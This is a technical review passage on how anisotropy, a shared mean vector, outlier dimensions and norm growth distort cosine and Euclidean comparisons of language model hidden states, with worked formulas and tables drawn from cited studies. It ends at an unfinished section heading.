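# Measurement artifacts in distance-based claims about representation change: anisotropy, outlier dimensions and norm growth

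## What a distance between hidden states can and cannot show

A large language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The distance between two vectors can grow for reasons unrelated to the content of the text, and it can stay small even when the content changes a great deal. This is a problem for much research on these models, which relies on comparing vectors. For example, when a word's vectors in two sentences are far apart, researchers usually conclude that the model treats the two uses differently. Studies of translation, further training and long conversations use the same reasoning.

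### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state is its vector at a given layer. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers, and each of its hidden states has 2,304 coordinates.

Each layer combines an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, with a feed-forward network, which works on every token separately. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, write the step as

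$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ stands for the attention step and the feed-forward network together. The residual stream is this running sum, and its value at a given layer is the hidden state.

The function Norm rescales the vector before the layer works on it. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its $d$ coordinates, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The older layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. Doubling a vector also doubles the divisor, so the result stays the same. As McClendon and colleagues point out, the next layer's computation therefore depends far more on the hidden state's direction than on its scale. Scale still has some effect, because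 the layer's update is added to the unnormalized vector, and an update of fixed size turns a large vector less than a small one.

Texts differ in their number of tokens, so comparing whole texts requires one vector per text. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all $n$ tokens, $\bar h = \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t$. Another common choice is to keep only the last token's hidden state.

### Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

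Two scores dominate this research. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors $x$ and $y$,

$$\|x-y\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2},$$

and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

Here $\|x\| = \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$ is the norm of $x$, its distance from the origin. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Many papers report $1-\cos(x,y)$ and call it cosine distance or drift.

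Euclidean distance ignores a shift that both vectors share: adding the same vector to $x$ and to $y$ leaves their difference as it was. Cosine does not ignore such a shift, and a large enough one brings any two vectors close to a cosine of 1. Cosine ignores scale instead. Multiplying either vector by a positive number changes nothing in the angle, while it changes the Euclidean distance. For two vectors with the same norm $r$ the scores obey

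$$\|x-y\|^2 = 2r^2\,(1-\cos(x,y)),$$

so a pair with cosine 0.98 lies 2 units apart when $r$ is 10 and 20 units apart when $r$ is 100.

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) uses cosine because it is robust to changes of magnitude, and treats directional change as the better indicator that a layer is doing meaningful work. But magnitude can carry information, so cosine is not a safe default either. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) predicts whether a model's answer is correct from how far its hidden states move over time and across layers. On the Qwen3 models, the cosine versions of that predictor did much worse than the Euclidean one, and the cosine version that tracked change over time often fell below chance. Cosine was competitive on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which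 are not reasoning models of the same kind.

### Claims that rest on distances

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) lists about ten uses of these scores, from studying ambiguous words to measuring social bias. Most claims about change come from five comparisons.

Linguists compare the same word in different contexts. To find out whether a word changed its meaning, they collect its uses from an older and a newer body of text and average the distance over all pairs with one use from each period:

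$$\mathrm{APD} = \frac{1}{|U_1||U_2|}\sum_{u\in U_1}\sum_{v\in U_2} d(u,v).$$

*Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) tries this average pairwise distance with Euclidean, cosine and rank-based versions of $d$. Human annotators have graded how much the test words changed, and *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026) correlates their ranking of the words with the ranking by score in seven languages. This validates only the order of the words. The raw value is harder to interpret because a word with two stable senses, such as "bank", has a positive average distance between the periods even if its use hasn't changed.

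Other studies follow the same token across layers. *DepthBench* (2026) measures the angle between hidden states at different depths and interprets a smaller angle as less representational change. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies later layers as idle where neighbouring layers have a cosine above 0.95, on the grounds that they add little new information. But similarity alone does not establish what a layer contributes to the model's function, as *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) notes in a study of transformers for three-dimensional vision. Removing the layers is a more direct test. In the comparison of AR (autoregressive) and diffusion models mentioned above, LLaDA, a diffusion language model with cosines above 0.9 in its early layers, kept 94% of its score on grade-school mathematics after losing six layers, while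 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lacks that run of high cosines, fell to 42% after losing four. The cosines are consistent with these results, but most of the evidence about function comes from removing the layers.

A third comparison is between early and late points in a text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers, and then replayed conversations to the model. They measured position along the classifier's direction, which is narrower than overall distance. As a conversation about machine consciousness went on, answers to questions on that topic moved to the other side of the classifier's boundary, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. The science questions serve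 as a control because they followed the same conversation, so a shift common to all late tokens could not explain the difference. It is less certain what the direction represents. In a warm-up experiment, a simpler classifier's labels flipped when the prompt said it was "opposite day", which suggests that the classifier had partly learned to detect which answer the model was likely to give.

Comparisons between languages usually rely on translated sentences. *LinguaMap* (2026) mean-pools each prompt, takes the cosine between English and the other language at every layer, and claims that this "robustly captures global, sequence-level semantic alignment". *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports that, in its models, the cosine between Finnish sentences and their English translations rises between layers 4 and 6, stays high through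 the middle layers and drops after layer 22. Finnish sentences paired with random English sentences follow the same pattern. The rise is therefore evidence of shared meaning only if it is larger for translations than for random pairs.

The last comparison is between versions of a model before and after further training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) examines a model after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and reports a cosine drift of 0.013 at layer 1 and 0.51 at layer 28. These numbers show that training changed layer 28 about forty times as much as layer 1 only if a given cosine represents the same amount of change at both depths. The paper also measures the direction that separates reasoning from memorization, which changes most around layer 15 and partly recovers afterwards, although the overall drift is largest at layer 28.

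In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this difficulty by comparing training conditions at a single layer. They taught a model invented facts about places and tracked how far its layer 14 representations of real places outside the training set drifted. Drift rose to about 5% in every condition during the first pass through the data, as the model learned the question format. It reached about 11% only under ordinary fine-tuning with invented names that resembled real ones ("Bergadena"), which was also the condition with serious forgetting. With random identifiers instead of names, drift stayed near 5%. Kaplan and colleagues therefore attribute only the excess over 5% to interference between similar names. A reader who saw only the 11% figure could easily have mistaken all of it for damage to the model's knowledge.

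### The shared inference and its premise

All of these claims infer that the content changed because the vectors are further apart. A nonzero distance is not enough to support that inference. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* (ICML 2026) builds on the finding that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for text generators, almost surely give distinct prompts distinct hidden states. Even two differently worded prompts with the same meaning will therefore almost surely be some distance apart.

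Inferring a larger change in content from a larger distance requires a premise about everything else that moves the vectors. Suppose a hidden state depends on the content $c$ of the text and on a nuisance $n$, such as the position of the token. A larger distance shows a larger change in $c$ only if $n$ stayed the same or the distance does not depend on $n$. Inferring unchanged content from a small distance requires a different premise, that a change in $c$ would still visibly change the distance at the level of $n$ that is present.

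In a toy model with three coordinates, the first two carry the content and the third carries none. The vectors $(3,4,10)$ and $(3,4,20)$ have the same content because they differ only in the third coordinate. Their Euclidean distance is 10 and their cosine is $225/\sqrt{125\cdot 425}$, about 0.98. The vectors $(3,4,20)$ and $(-3,-4,20)$ have opposite content, but their distance is also $\sqrt{6^2+8^2}=10$, and their cosine is $375/425$, about 0.88, which many readers would take for strong similarity. Without the third coordinate, the two cosines would be 1 and −1.

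In this pair of cases cosine at least puts the reversal further away than the null change. Other values of the third coordinate undo even that:

| Vectors | Content | Euclidean distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 10) and (3, 4, 20) | unchanged | 10 | 0.98 |
| (3, 4, 20) and (−3, −4, 20) | reversed | 10 | 0.88 |
| (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 20) | unchanged | 20 | 0.24 |
| (3, 4, 200) and (−3, −4, 200) | reversed | 10 | 0.999 |

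Even in a trained model, the size of a coordinate need not match its importance. If the next step multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$, replacing $h$ with $Dh$ and $W$ with $WD^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix $D$. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this to two small image classifiers, and all predictions stayed identical. The cosine between pairs of hidden states changed by 0.13 on average in the network for handwritten digits and by 0.05 in the network for photographs. In both, the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a mean overlap (shared members divided by all members) of about 0.72. Identical predictions therefore do not guarantee identical cosines. Fewer choices of $D$ preserve the output inside a language model, because RMSNorm depends on the norm of the vector, which most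 choices of $D$ change. Rotations preserve the norm, but they also preserve cosines and distances.

*Beyond Scalars* (2026) agrees that, in language models, a large Euclidean distance need not mean a significant change in meaning. It instead measures a displacement $v$ by $\|W_U v\|$, where $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final hidden state into a score for each word in the vocabulary. In the toy model, this measure would correctly ignore a third coordinate with no weight in $W_U$. At an intermediate layer, however, it also ignores any part of $v$ that later layers still use but $W_U$ does not pick up directly.

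A movement in hidden states can be real and have consequences, yet be unrelated to the property under study. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, had Gemma 2 2B classify online comments and compared its hidden states at layer 18 under the original instruction and under altered contexts. An automatically optimized instruction gave a cosine of 0.902 with the original and improved the classification, while padding of matched length gave 0.961 and made it worse. Aleksandrov and colleagues conclude that such a displacement shows that a state moved, but not whether the movement matters for the task.

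### Artifacts, noise and real changes of another kind

An artifact is a change in the score that the claimed property did not cause. The distance of 10 in the first row of the table is an artifact if the claim is about content. An artifact can also hide a change, as the large third coordinate does in the last row.

Sampling noise depends on which sentences happen to be in the sample. It raises the average in some samples and lowers it in others, and it shrinks as the sample grows, whereas an artifact does not. If the third coordinate is larger in every late token than in every early one, a million pairs give the same wrong answer as a hundred, with narrower error bars.

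Representations can also differ in real ways that aren't semantic. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) takes parallel sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French and computes the cosine distance of each to the average vector of each language. Most sentences group by language, although their content is the same. A model needs information about which language to continue in, so the distance reflects a difference it can use. Whether such a difference counts as an artifact depends on the property that the researcher claims to measure. Here the distance supports the claim that the model separates the languages, but it would be an artifact if used to claim that the model represents the sentences as having different meanings.

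A handful of causes produce most of the known artifacts in language models. Hidden states at a layer share a large common mean vector, which raises the cosine even between unrelated inputs (researchers call the resulting uneven spread of directions anisotropy). A few outlier dimensions, between one and five in the models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, can determine most of a cosine or Euclidean score. Massive activations are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, typically the first, and they can dominate any comparison that includes those tokens. Norms tend to grow from layer to layer, and according to *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* this is the main reason raw Euclidean distances increase with depth even between prompts of random tokens. Mitra and Kumar (2026) show in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* that when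 hidden states share a mean vector, the cosine between two mean-pooled texts also rises with their number of tokens, whatever the texts are about.

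## The shared mean vector and the cosine baseline

Hidden states in real models share a component that acts like the large third coordinate in the toy model. In many language models, the average hidden state at a given layer, taken over thousands of unrelated tokens, is a long vector. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be close to zero.

### Two measures of anisotropy

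This average is the common mean vector, $\mu$. It depends on the layer and the pool of inputs, so a study has to state both. Subtracting it from a hidden state $h$ leaves the content component, $u = h - \mu$. The name is slightly imprecise, because $u$ includes everything that varies between tokens, such as position and language as well as meaning.

The usual measure of anisotropy is the baseline cosine $b$, the mean cosine similarity of randomly paired inputs at one layer. Another is the energy ratio, which compares the size of the variation with the size of the mean:

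$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|u\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

A small ρ means that the hidden states form a compact cloud far from the origin. They all lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, so $b$ is high.

Both measures detect only how far the mean of the vectors is from the origin. If half of the vectors pointed one way along a line and half pointed the opposite way, μ would be zero and $b$ would be close to zero, even though the vectors took only two directions. A low $b$ therefore rules out a large shared mean but not other forms of anisotropy.

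### From the mean vector to the cosine

Two assumptions are enough to connect $b$ with ρ. The first is that all content components at a layer have the same norm. The second is that each of them is orthogonal to μ. Let $c$ be the cosine between the content components of two hidden states. The dot product of the hidden states is then

$$h_1\cdot h_2 = \|\mu\|^2 + u_1\cdot u_2 = \|\mu\|^2(1+\rho c),$$

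and each has the squared norm $\|\mu\|^2(1+\rho)$. Dividing gives

$$\cos(h_1,h_2) = \frac{1+\rho c}{1+\rho} = b + (1-b)\,c, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

Content components average to zero by construction, which justifies the symbol $b$. For independently drawn pairs, $c$ therefore also averages to zero, and the mean cosine is $1/(1+\rho)$. This result is derived from the two assumptions, and the studies below were not designed to test it.

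The formula reproduces the cosine in the toy example. The vectors $(3,4,20)$ and $(-3,-4,20)$ have the mean $(0,0,20)$ and content components of norm 5, so $\rho = 25/400$ and $b = 0.94$. With $c=-1$, the cosine is $0.94 - 0.06 = 0.88$. At this baseline, no pair can have a cosine below 0.88.

Cosine distance takes an even simpler form:

$$1-\cos(h_1,h_2) = (1-b)(1-c).$$

The reported distance is $1-b$ times the distance between the content components, and $1-b$ changes from layer to layer. The GRPO drifts were 0.013 at layer 1 and 0.51 at layer 28, a fortyfold difference. As an invented example, if the two versions of the model had the same mean vector at each layer, and $b$ were 0.98 at layer 1 and 0.2 at layer 28, dividing by $1-b$ would give content drifts of 0.65 and 0.64, and the difference would almost disappear. If $b$ instead rises with depth, as it often does, the correction widens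 the gap.

### How large the baseline is

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, report the size of the mean vector in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B. They ran web text through both models and averaged the hidden states of each of the 1,000 most frequent token types (vocabulary entries such as "was") to get a centroid for each type. They then averaged the centroids and measured how far a typical centroid lies from that overall mean. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, the distance is about 0.8 times the norm of the mean. At the last layer it is 0.3 times, because the mean has grown faster than the spread around it.

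Squaring this ratio gives a rough ρ, and the formula turns ρ into a baseline:

| Model and layer | Distance to mean ÷ norm of mean | Estimated ρ | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 (input) | 1.12 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 (last) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 0 (input) | 3.07 | 9.42 | 0.10 |
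| Gemma-2 2B, layer 6 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 14 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 26 (last) | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The two models' baselines differ in shape as well as level. GPT-2's is flat through the middle of the network and jumps at the end, while Gemma-2's climbs until about layer 14 and then fluctuates. A correction worked out on one model will therefore not transfer to the other.

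These estimates are probably too high for single tokens, because the centroids leave out the variation among occurrences of the same type. Adler and colleagues find that token type explains 40% of the variance at GPT-2's input. Dividing ρ by 0.40 to include the missing variation would lower the estimate of $b$ there from 0.44 to about 0.24.

### Ethayarajh's test of context-specificity

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made the baseline cosine a standard quantity. Ethayarajh asked whether a model gives a word a new vector in each context or reuses a small set of vectors, one for each sense. He compared GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that reads text in both directions) and ELMo (an older recurrent model). The sentences came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, where the same words recur in different sentences. For example,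 "dog" appears in a sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off his back. He left out words with fewer than five distinct contexts.

His main score, self-similarity, is the average cosine between the hidden states of one word $w$ in its $n$ contexts:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(h_j,h_k).$$

A model that ignored context would have a self-similarity of 1. Ethayarajh saw that anisotropy makes lower values harder to interpret. If any two random words have a cosine of 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 indicates strong dependence on context, because the word's own uses are less alike than unrelated words. He therefore estimated $b$ at each layer from 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences and subtracted it from the self-similarity.

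The baselines were high. In GPT-2, the random-pair cosine was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 through 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer. The table also gives 0.60 at layer 6. The two values should not match this closely, because the table describes centroids, but the cosine changes with depth in the same way in both.

After the subtraction, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific representations and that those in GPT-2's last layer are almost maximally context-specific. Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest self-similarity scores, though they have few senses. He inferred that the variety of a word's contexts affects its self-similarity more than its number of senses does.

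### Testing the conclusion

Ethayarajh did not consider how subtracting $b$ affects a score whose range depends on $b$. Under the mean-plus-content model, raw self-similarity is $b+(1-b)c$, where $c$ is now the average over pairs of uses of the word. Subtracting $b$ removes the offset but leaves $(1-b)c$, which is still compressed by the factor $1-b$. A word with $c=0.5$ has an adjusted self-similarity of 0.40 in a layer where $b=0.2$ and 0.025 in a layer where $b=0.95$, even though its uses are equally alike in both layers.

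With the GPT-2 estimates from the table, the same $c=0.5$ gives an adjusted score of 0.20 at layer 6 and 0.04 at layer 12. The score would fall almost fivefold with no change in how the model treats context. The adjusted score also cannot exceed $1-b$, so in a layer where random pairs have a cosine near 1, every word appears almost maximally context-specific. Ethayarajh noted that rising context-specificity always came with rising anisotropy, which is the pattern the algebra produces when $c$ is constant.

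His conclusion could still be right, and a centered measurement supports it. Adler and colleagues split the variance of hidden states around the overall mean into a part between token types and a part within them. The share between types, $\eta^2$, is an average of $c$ over same-type pairs, with more weight on longer vectors, and μ no longer contributes to it. This follows because the expected dot product between the content components of two independent uses of one type is the squared distance from the type's centroid to μ. Averaging this over types and dividing by the mean squared norm of the content components gives $\eta^2$.

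In GPT-2 this share falls with depth. The raw version starts at 0.40, and a version that weights all coordinates equally falls from 0.90 at the input to about 0.25 by layer 11. In Gemma-2 the equal-weight version falls from 0.85 to about 0.15. Uses of the same token do grow less alike in the upper layers, at least among the 1,000 most frequent types, so Ethayarajh was right about the direction of the change. But his score could not have established it, and the extreme value he found in GPT-2's last layer provides little information about that layer. The variance measurements cover each layer's input, so they exclude the final output, where the baseline is highest.

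### Rescaling and centering

The simplest repair is to divide by what subtraction leaves behind:

$$\frac{\mathrm{raw}-b}{1-b} = c.$$

Anyone can apply this to published averages, since it needs only the raw cosine and the baseline. However, it magnifies errors in the raw cosine by a factor of $1/(1-b)$. An error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.2 in $c$ at $b=0.95$, and an error of 1 at $b=0.99$, where the result is useless.

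Rescaling also depends on the equal-norm assumption. Suppose μ has norm 10, and the content components have norm 5 for half of the tokens and norm 10 for the other half. Two tokens with content norm 5 and $c=0.5$ have a raw cosine of $112.5/125=0.90$. Two tokens with content norm 10 and the same $c$ have a raw cosine of $150/200=0.75$. The baseline over the whole pool is 0.64, so the rescaled scores are 0.72 for the first pair and 0.30 for the second, even though their content is equally similar.

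Centering avoids this problem. It subtracts μ from each hidden state and takes the cosine of what remains:

$$c = \frac{(h_1-\mu)\cdot(h_2-\mu)}{\|h_1-\mu\|\,\|h_2-\mu\|}.$$

In the example, it returns 0.5 for both pairs. It requires the hidden states and a good estimate of μ at the same layer, so published averages alone are not enough. It does not require equal norms or orthogonality.

The mean μ must be computed from a pool much larger than the set under comparison. If a researcher centers $N$ vectors on their own average, the centered vectors sum to zero, and the average dot product between different vectors is exactly $-1/(N-1)$ times their mean squared norm. Ten centered vectors of equal norm therefore have an average cosine of −0.11. Two vectors centered on their own midpoint always have a cosine of −1, even if they represent nearly identical sentences. Even a large pool can be unsuitable,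 because centering removes anything that all its members share, which may include the property under study.

### What centering changes in practice

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the shared mean affects the cosine similarity researchers use to check whether sparse autoencoders are stable across training runs. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites hidden states as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Two autoencoders with different random starting points often learn different dictionaries, which casts doubt on both. Archetypal sparse autoencoders, which build every dictionary entry as a weighted average of fixed cluster centers in the data, seemed more stable because the cosine between entries from different runs was high.

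Cluster centers of uncentered hidden states all include the shared mean vector μ. At layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, centering reduced the mean cosine between cluster centers from 0.362 to 0.002. In the vision model DINOv2, it reduced the mean cosine from 0.298 to −0.001. Subtracting the mean almost guarantees a value near zero, so the drop confirms that μ produced the 0.362. It is weaker evidence for Brzozowski and Chung's further suggestion that the centered directions are isotropic.

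They describe the bias as making any two centers look 0.30 to 0.36 closer. By the formula, the inflation is $b(1-c)$, so it reaches 0.36 only for unrelated centers. It falls to 0.18 at $c=0.5$ and to zero for identical centers. A stability score matches each entry with its nearest counterpart, so its inflation is smaller than the quoted range, though it still favors any method that keeps entries near μ.

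The larger problem with archetypal stability was that both runs began from the same cluster centers, so their dictionaries were identical before training. When Brzozowski and Chung centered the data and gave each run its own random start, the archetypal dictionaries ended about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary ones.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested centering on a different comparison. Using images and captions from the COCO dataset, they measured how many of an item's ten nearest neighbors were shared between each pair of 30 sets of representations. The sets came from language models, text and image embedding models, and models trained on both text and images. Subtracting each model's own mean and rescaling the vectors to norm 1 raised the overlap for every pair of models.

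Centering changed the overlap, so the assumptions behind $b+(1-b)c$ do not hold exactly. If they did, raw cosine would increase with $c$ and every item would keep the same neighbors. The shared mean therefore reorders neighbors as well as compressing the scale. Unequal norms are one likely cause. An item with a short content component lies close to μ in direction, so it has a fairly high cosine with everything and becomes a neighbor of items it has little to do with. The higher agreement between models after centering suggests that much of this reordering is specific to each model, but it does not show that the new neighbors are more accurate. Bangachev and colleagues say that the mean is only a first-order part of what separates models.

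An alternative is to redefine the angle. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, find that pairwise angles in GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma models are not centered on 90°. They attribute the shift to the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. They replace the dot product with $x^\top S y$, where $S=(DD^\top)^{-1}$ and the columns of $D$ are the units from which the model builds its representations. This recenters the angles on 90°.

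Suppose the columns of $D$ are the hidden states themselves. Then, up to a common factor, the mean squared norm of a hidden state under the new product equals the number of coordinates $d$, while the squared norm of the mean is at most 1. The baseline $1/(1+\rho)$ is therefore at most $1/d$, or about 0.0004 for the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma-2 2B. But this product also gives every direction equal weight, including directions in which the hidden states barely vary. Centering removes the offset without changing the rest of the geometry, so it is easier to interpret when the offset is the only concern.

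### Whether transformers are inherently anisotropic

An early explanation for the offset was that the training loss keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens, which make up most of the vocabulary, in one common direction. If so, models without rare tokens should have little anisotropy.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested the prediction on models that read characters or bytes. All of them had a substantial random-pair cosine in at least one layer, and the models that also predict characters or bytes seemed to have higher values. In speech models, which have no input text vocabulary, the random-pair cosine averaged at least 0.2 in every layer. These results imply that rare tokens cannot be the whole cause of anisotropy.

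Godey and colleagues propose that a shared vector develops because training favors sharp attention, concentrated on few tokens, and the shared vector makes this easier to achieve. They took a transformer block with untrained weights and added a shared vector of increasing length to its inputs. The outputs were always slightly more anisotropic than the inputs, and attention concentrated on fewer tokens as the vector grew. In training checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and key vectors (whose dot products determine where attention goes) drifted along a common line while attention sharpened. These results fit the proposal, but the checkpoints come from one BERT training run, and the researchers did not test whether attention would still sharpen if the drift were prevented.

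"Inherent" is too strong for their own results, since among the vision transformers MiT was isotropic and ViT had low cosines throughout. Machina and Mercer (2024) argued the opposite in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, citing the isotropic embedding spaces of the larger Pythia language models. The 0.362 in Pythia-160m does not contradict them, since it comes from a small model and a middle layer. A single trained transformer without the offset shows that the architecture does not force it. The untrained-block experiment supports the narrower claim that the architecture tends toward anisotropy and that training can strengthen or undo this tendency.

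Godey and colleagues also doubt that a shared drift always explains anisotropy. Across the layers of GPT-2 and several speech and character models, they found no significant correlation between the average cosine and the norm of the mean vector. But the norm of μ is the wrong quantity to test. The baseline depends on ρ, which compares the mean with the spread. In the GPT-2 measurements by Adler and colleagues, the norm of the mean rises from 35 at layer 1 to 59 at layer 7, the spread rises with it, and their ratio stays near 0.8. The correlation can be weak even though the offset fully accounts for the cosine. In fact, the average cosine of independent pairs always equals the squared norm of the average unit-length vector,

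$$b = \left\|\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{h}{\|h\|}\right]\right\|^2,$$

so a positive baseline without a shared direction is impossible. That direction may still owe most of its length to a few coordinates.

Researchers have more recently looked for the cause in training. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) extracted the main directions of variation from hidden states during training and compared them with the same number of control directions. The gradients, which determine how the weights change, were unusually strong along the extracted directions. Training therefore tends to reinforce directions that are already prominent. This result concerns uneven spread in general and does not establish where the mean vector comes from.

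Their measurements of token embeddings also point to the data and the training objective. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens moved less between checkpoints than those of rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5. In EuroBERT, which was trained to fill in masked words, on data balanced across languages, the correlation was −0.2 in one version and 0.1 in another.

### Whether anisotropy harms the model

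Researchers first treated anisotropy as a defect. Ethayarajh suggested penalizing it in the training objective, because removing the mean had improved older, static word vectors.

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Livescu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for harm. They measured the average cosine distance between final-layer vectors for 100,000 text segments and compared it with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Segments with lower perplexity had more widely dispersed vectors in Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen models. The relation was stronger in deeper layers and emerged mainly through training. In a separate experiment, adding a loss that pushed vectors apart lowered perplexity. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because it changes the dispersion directly, although the extra loss could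 also help for some other reason.

Li and colleagues interpret dispersion as finer discrimination between contexts, but their distances are uncentered. The average cosine distance between random pairs is $1-b$, which can rise because μ shrinks relative to the content components, even if the arrangement of those components stays the same.

They tried to rule out the related worry that good models only separate unrelated texts by collecting 500 groups of 100 contexts, where each group shared the same ten-token continuation. They found that distances within groups also grew during training. But a shrinking mean vector would widen angles both within and between groups. Repeating the measurement after subtracting the mean would distinguish the two explanations.

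There is also evidence that some anisotropy is useful. Bernas and colleagues cite findings that full isotropy can conflict with forming clusters and with linear classification, and that regularizing the geometry during training sometimes works better when it preserves or increases anisotropy. Much of this evidence concerns variation concentrated in a few directions, which can occur even when the mean is zero. Penalizing the shared mean is a different intervention from penalizing uneven variation, so a benefit from one does not imply a benefit from the other.

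## A few coordinates that dominate the score

In language models, the shared mean vector usually gets most of its length from one or a few coordinates. Adler and colleagues report that every transformer they examined has a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times larger than the median. These outlier dimensions can raise the baseline cosine, and some vary so much between tokens that they largely determine which pairs look similar.

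### Splitting cosine by coordinate

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{x_i y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

The average of the $i$-th term over random pairs is that coordinate's contribution to the baseline cosine $b$, and these contributions add up to $b$. If 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of $b$.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured these contributions in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet (a model that learns to predict words in shuffled order). All four have 768 coordinates and 12 layers. They ran the models on 85,000 tokens from random Wikipedia articles, 128 tokens at a time, and averaged the results over 500,000 random pairs.

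In XLNet's layers 10 and 11, one coordinate accounted for 99.0% and 99.6% of $b$. In the other transformers, one to three coordinates dominated $b$ in the most anisotropic layers. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that store one fixed vector per word, no coordinate accounted for more than 11%. After Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the five largest contributors, $b$ was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model.

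They then tested whether the same coordinates also account for the differences in cosine between pairs. They computed each pair's cosine with and without the top coordinates, then squared the correlation between the two sets of cosines. This $r^2$ is the share of variance in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates can explain.

| Model and layer | Baseline $b$ | Share of $b$ from the top coordinate | $r^2$ without the top one | $r^2$ without the top three |
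|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, the cosine computed without the top coordinate is almost unrelated to the cosine over all 768 coordinates. In the early layers of most of the models, deleting the top coordinate changed the cosine little.

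Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the test with Euclidean distance, deleting the coordinates with the highest variance. Their Euclidean values for RoBERTa and XLNet match the cosine values to three decimals at every layer, probably because of a copying error. The GPT-2 and BERT values differ from the cosine values and are more informative. A few coordinates can dominate one score at a layer without dominating the other. In GPT-2, deleting three coordinates at layer 11 left an $r^2$ of 0.974 for Euclidean distance, although the cosine at that layer depends heavily on three coordinates. At layer 9, deleting three coordinates left a Euclidean $r^2$ of 0.002.

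### One coordinate with a mean of 180

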